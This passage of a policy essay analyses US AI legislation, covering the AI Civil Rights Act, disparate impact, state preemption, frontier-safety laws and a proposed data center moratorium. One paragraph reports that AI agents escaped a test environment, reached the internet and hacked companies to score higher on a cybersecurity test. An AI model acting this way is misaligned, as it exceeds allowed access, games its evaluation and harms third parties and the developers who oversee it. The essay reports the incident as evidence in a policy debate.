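To see how the steps would fit together, suppose the imaginary bank buys its lending model from a software company, and a woman from the Black neighbourhood plans to apply for a mortgage. Before the bank uses the model, both companies must consider whether it could plausibly cause harm. Because the model was trained on the loan officers' decisions, they should conclude that it could, and hire independent auditors. The auditors find the 20-point gap in approvals and recommend training the model on repayment instead. Both companies must take reasonable steps to prevent the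 harm, certify that the model is unlikely to have a disparate impact, send the audits to the FTC and publish summaries.

The bank certifies the model without fixing it. The woman receives a notice of at most 500 words when she first deals with the algorithm, and the bank then refuses her a loan. Existing credit law already entitles her to the bank's reasons, and the Act doesn't require any further explanation. If the FTC has finished its rules, she may be able to appeal to a human, but that person could easily be one of the loan officers whose decisions trained the model.

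She can also sue, after notifying the FTC and her state's attorney general, and the bank can't use a clause in her contract to force her into private arbitration. A court could award triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If it counted one violation for each of the 200 creditworthy people the model wrongly refuses, the total would be at least $3 million. A state attorney general could seek a penalty of 4% of the bank's average annual revenue. The published audit may help her more than any of these remedies, because without it she would have to sue before she could see how the model treats other people.

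All of this depends on the bank first deciding that harm was plausible. If it had decided otherwise, it would have filed its reasoning with the FTC and hired no auditor. The FTC would have two years to specify what companies must consider at that stage, and a vague rule would let many of them exempt themselves from the audit.

### How good is the evidence?

Pressley's claim that lenders are 80% more likely to reject Black applicants almost certainly comes from an investigation that Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner published in The Markup, a technology news site, in August 2021. Markey called it "a 2019 report" when he launched the bill, but it is the data that are from 2019. The reporters analysed more than two million applications for conventional home loans and controlled for 17 factors, including income and debt. Markey blamed the gap partly on biased algorithms, but the public data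 do not include the recommendations made by the lenders' software.

The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The reporters could not include them because regulators remove them from the public data. Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, economists in the Federal Reserve System, later used confidential records that contained credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. They found that differences in measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of it.

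The lenders were largely right, and 80% is a poor estimate of how differently they treat two applicants with the same file. A gap of a few percentage points can still matter. If lenders refuse 5% of one group and 7% of another, they refuse the second group 40% more often. Credit scores can also carry earlier inequality into a new decision. Controlling for them helps show whether lenders treat similar applicants alike, but disparate impact also raises the question of whether another measure would predict repayment just as well with less unequal results.

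Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with each candidate's race and sex assigned at random. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. This effect is much smaller than the one Markey described when he cited a study in which, he said, résumé tools "almost never selected Black male names". An and colleagues tested older general-purpose models rather than the hiring products employers buy, so their results are a good reason to test those products but weak evidence of how biased they are.

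*Mobley v. Workday* may show how far existing law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers that used Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could sue Workday as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 she let his age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

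### The dispute over unequal effects

Opponents of new legislation can point to Mobley's progress as a sign that existing laws work. Glenn Youngkin, then the Republican governor of Virginia, made the general argument in March 2025 when he vetoed a state bill on high-risk AI. He wrote that there were "many laws currently in place" against discriminatory practices, and that the bill would put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups".

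The first point is only partly convincing. Existing law lets Mobley sue after a rejection, but it rarely requires companies to test their software beforehand, and it took him more than two years to get from his first complaint to a collective action. Youngkin's second point is a problem for Pressley's bill, which has no exemption for small firms. A landlord with ten apartments who used tenant-screening software would need an evaluation and possibly an auditor. The software company would have to share its own audit on request, which should reduce the landlord's cost. Congress could also exempt small firms that use an audited product as intended, and the public would probably lose little protection.

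The deeper objection is to disparate impact itself. Trump argued in an April 2025 executive order that it "all but requires" businesses to "engage in racial balancing". Some Democrats share part of this worry. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI discrimination law in 2024, he complained that it regulated results "regardless of intent". The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but warned that without safeguards they could lead to "numerical quotas". The imaginary bank, facing $15,000 per violation, could approve more people from the Black neighbourhood until the gap disappeared, without considering who was likely to repay.

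Supporters can reply that the Act does not demand equal results, and that companies can often reduce a gap by choosing a better measure. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described an algorithm that used patients' past medical costs to predict who needed extra care. Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less than equally sick white patients, which made them look healthier. Researchers reduced the bias without a quota by having the algorithm predict illness more directly. But a better measure is not always clear, and when it isn't, a cautious company might well aim for equal numbers to avoid a lawsuit.

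Trump's order also directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its lending rules. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the order could not repeal that statute, so private plaintiffs can still use it. But the claim that existing law is enough became much weaker once the government stopped enforcing the part that deals with unequal effects.

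The same change exposes a weakness in the Act, which relies on the FTC to write the rules on appeals and audits. An FTC that shared Trump's view could write weak rules or miss its deadlines. Individuals and states would then have to do most of the enforcement through lawsuits.

### Who gets to regulate?

States have moved faster than Congress. In 2025, 38 of them adopted or enacted about 100 laws related to AI, according to MeriTalk. The budget bill that the House passed that May would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. Markey said in December that technology companies were lobbying to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill, which Congress then passed without one.

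Companies and their allies argue that a patchwork of state rules slows innovation and helps China. Complying with different rules does cost money. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, Illinois bans discriminatory effects when employers use AI, and a firm that sells in both places must satisfy both. Pressley objects that a moratorium would leave the public with no protection while Congress did nothing. Her objection is strongest against proposals without a federal standard, such as the House's ban. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties, including Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, also urged Congress to leave states free to regulate.

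On December 11, 2025, Trump tried another route, signing an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states' federal broadband money. The order exempted state child safety laws from the preemption he wanted Congress to enact. It singled out Colorado's law, on the theory that a ban on unequal effects could force AI models to "produce false results". The fight over preemption is therefore partly a continuation of the dispute over disparate impact.

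An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. No general moratorium on state AI laws was in force in late 2026, so states could enforce them unless a court blocked them.

The AI Civil Rights Act would set a national minimum and leave other state and local requirements in place, so industry would not get the single rulebook it wants. A hiring-software firm, for example, would still have to meet New York City's and Illinois's requirements as well as the FTC's. Congress could instead offer companies one set of rules in return for protections as strong as the Act's. That would answer much of Pressley's objection to the 2025 moratorium, but states would lose the power to add stronger protections when new problems appeared.

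## Civil rights, frontier safety and the progressive Democrats

The dispute over whether to prioritize present harms or a possible catastrophe became public in March 2023. More than a thousand technologists and academics signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

### The case for putting present harms first

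Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. The letter had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and they disliked how it used their work. They argued that AI's harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do, pointing to exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

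This argument is largely about responsibility. If Congress thinks of AI as a force that might one day escape human control, it can overlook the bank that chose the model, which a law could regulate today. The argument is also about who has to wait. A family wrongly refused a home this year has a known injury with a known remedy, and telling it to wait until lawmakers have dealt with a predicted danger treats its loss as unimportant.

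AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* extends the concern about corporate power to data centers' use of land and electricity. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says a new data center can raise utility bills for a whole region. It describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. The institute wants a national halt to new data centers because a town cannot solve that problem alone.

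### The case for putting catastrophe first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The main reason to put this risk first is that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Lawmakers usually improve rules after something goes wrong, as when a bank discriminates and someone sues. That approach fails if the first serious accident kills millions of people or leaves nobody able to switch the system off. The victims would include the people Pressley wants to protect. Even a fairly small chance of such an accident could therefore justify acting before the danger is proven.

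The 2023 signers had to argue mostly from what future systems might do. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gebru and her co-authors' description of "powerful digital minds" as imaginary now looks badly dated. The incident is strong evidence that developers can lose control of a capable system, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into two companies falls far short of killing everyone.

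A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) described their concern as intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even executives who would like more time have a reason to keep going.

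Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and then went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI takes over building its successors, and a further provision would pace frontier development as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

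Amodei has an obvious conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. This conflict is a good reason to give enforcement to someone other than the companies, but it has little bearing on whether the risks are real. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed the September essay, but the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

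### Two models, two kinds of law

Suppose a lender's mortgage-scoring model has a million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from a million applications in ten passes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each example in each pass, or 6 × 10¹³ in total. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is over a trillion times the lender's total.

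SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same thresholds. A large bank could have that much revenue, but neither law would apply to its scoring model, because the model is too small and is built for only one task.

The two measures also define harm differently. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A lender whose model wrongly denied loans to 10,000 Black families would do great harm without meeting that definition. The AI Civil Rights Act would cover the model regardless of its size, because it affects access to credit.

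Suppose an AI company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only for its own research. The AI Civil Rights Act would not apply, because the model makes no decisions about anyone's loan, job or benefits. SB 53 would apply if the company passed the revenue threshold. The company would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from the model's internal use, and send California summaries of its assessments. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report one to New York. If it also used the model to rank its own job applicants, all three laws could apply.

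Three state frontier-safety laws rely mainly on disclosure, and the lead lawmakers behind them doubt that this is enough. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the labs to agree on a shared framework for pacing development and wrote that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

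The two kinds of law barely overlap, so a legislature could pass both. Critics of the extinction debate worry that it won't, because dramatic warnings will draw attention away from bias and surveillance.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

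This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both, but it isn't evidence of what legislators do, because their committee time is limited. A member of Congress may have two staff working on technology and one chance to get an amendment into a larger bill. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of warnings from famous scientists might affect donors and journalists differently.

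The legislative record doesn't settle the question either. Congress has passed neither the AI Civil Rights Act nor a frontier-safety law, so it's hard to argue that one displaced the other. Illinois has enacted both a ban on discriminatory AI in employment and a frontier-safety law. Crowding out might more likely happen through a bargain in which Congress passes rules for frontier models and, in return, stops states from enforcing their own laws on AI discrimination. Pressley would then have lost those state protections to the frontier agenda, even if every voter still cared about bias.

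### What the data center bill would do

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez put both sets of concerns into one bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, including partly built ones, but leave existing centers running. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single server rack. This second test could cover a scientific supercomputer that never runs an AI model.

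The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If the term includes replacing old chips with new ones, the computing power available for AI in the United States would almost stop growing. Otherwise, companies could keep adding computing power inside existing buildings.

To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release. Reviewers would check that a product was safe and effective and did not threaten working families' health and well-being, "privacy and civil rights", or "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Data centers built after the moratorium could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to provide union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. Congress would then have to pass a new law expressly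 ending the moratorium, so a company could not end it by asking a court to declare the conditions met.

The bill sets no minimum size for an AI product, so both mortgage models and frontier models would need federal approval. But the bill would require that approval only before release. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and a company could avoid review by keeping a powerful model for its own use. A bank that built its own scoring model might also argue that it had never released the model.

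The bill's findings draw heavily on warnings about frontier AI. They include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and they quote the 2023 pause letter but not the reply by Gebru and her co-authors. None of the experts cited is a civil-rights researcher. The closest thing to a civil-rights warning comes from Oracle founder Larry Ellison, who predicted that constant recording would keep citizens on "their best behavior". The findings also cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in support of slowing down, although both supported it only if other countries did the same.

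Ocasio-Cortez made the civil-rights case more directly. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she cited ICE's work with AI companies to "surveil Americans", sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. When she introduced the House version in June, Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) referred to "long-term economic and social stability" where the bill has "the future of humanity". It also warned of "existential harm", so the difference may be one of emphasis.

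The bill would also ban exports of chips, servers and other hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Its sponsors say the ban would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI "that destroys the planet".

### Objections to the halt

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the moratorium "China First" and said the country could have guardrails without "handing the win on AI to China", as Fox News (2026) reported. The export ban partly answers this objection, because Chinese companies would lose access to American hardware. But China makes its own AI chips, and the ban would also affect allies. Japan or Britain would need comparable laws on job losses, union labour and community vetoes before it could buy American hardware for a large AI project. A six-month halt might do the United States little harm, but this one would last until Congress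 agreed on questions that have divided it for years.

The industry's main complaint is lost investment. Because the halt covers unfinished sites, many construction workers would lose work immediately, while the bill's union standards would help only those hired later. Supporters can reply that residents often pay for a data center through subsidies and higher utility bills. Portuondo (2026) reports in *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* that Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida rejected the idea that supporters are "anti-innovation".

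Some progressives prefer ordinary regulation. *Meet the progressive Democrat bucking data center moratoriums* (Skibell, 2026) reports that April Berg, a Democratic state legislator in Washington, urged her colleagues to write smart rules and avoid bans. Ocasio-Cortez has sometimes described a goal that such rules could meet. In March she said development could continue once companies provided their own energy and stopped "free riding" on the public, a much weaker condition than her bill sets.

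The most serious objection, for Pressley's purposes, is that a halt on data center construction would do little to address her concerns. A mortgage model can run on an ordinary office server, and ICE's face-scanning app already works, so lenders and agents could carry on as before. A halt is better suited to frontier risk, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but a company could still move existing machines from serving customers to training.

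The best reply from supporters of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is that it would give technology companies that badly need new data centers a reason to help pass AI legislation instead of blocking it. That could work on Microsoft or Amazon, but it would put very little pressure on the banks, landlords and employers that use small models, and a civil-rights law would need to bind them too. The AI Now Institute holds up the bill as a strong example, but its own recommendations include a time limit and a requirement that any federal rules leave states free to set stricter ones. The bill has neither provision, and both would improve it.

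### Where Pressley fits among progressives

By the end of August 2026, the House bill had 15 sponsors, all Democrats (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). They included Rashida Tlaib, who worked with Pressley on the housing bill, and Maxine Waters, the top Democrat on Pressley's Financial Services Committee. Pressley was not a sponsor, and no record has turned up of her joining later. Summer Lee, who co-leads the AI Civil Rights Act with Pressley, called for a pause on new data centers in October (Deto, *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*, 2026).

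Pressley took up the cause publicly on November 15, when she posted the list of 13 priorities that includes halting data centers. The others include reparations, Medicare for All and abolishing ICE, according to Fox News. Its account gives no reason for the proposed halt, which might reflect concern about electricity bills, pollution or AI itself. The account also doesn't mention the AI Civil Rights Act or facial recognition, but this doesn't mean she has dropped them, since a short list meant to provoke vetoes will favour causes that voters already recognise.

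Other progressives have been more specific. On November 17, Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centers were raising costs, straining the grid and polluting air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). She appeared with Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor of the House bill, and two newly elected members. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona focuses on AI itself. The day after the election, she called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, or AI that would far exceed human abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. In her post, she put both demands at the top of the Democratic agenda for "day 1".

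Massachusetts Democrats alone cover most of the range of positions. McGovern wants to halt construction, and Pressley has spent most of her effort on discrimination and surveillance. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Republican Jay Obernolte of California. According to her office, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, accept independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents. These bills could all pass together, but Trahan's is bipartisan and would require much less of Congress than McGovern's.

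The moratorium also has at least one powerful supporter outside the progressive wing. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House committee with main responsibility for the bill, endorsed a national halt in June (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). Days later, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said this was "certainly not a position that I've articulated" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Pallone's committee until January, remained firmly opposed in November (Patteson and Merino, 2026, *Daily on Energy*).

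Pressley plans to send Trump bills he dislikes and let voters see him veto them. Trump wants more data centers, and Democrats will be far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. But a moratorium would have to pass both chambers before he could veto it, so she would first need to persuade Democrats such as Jeffries and Fetterman.
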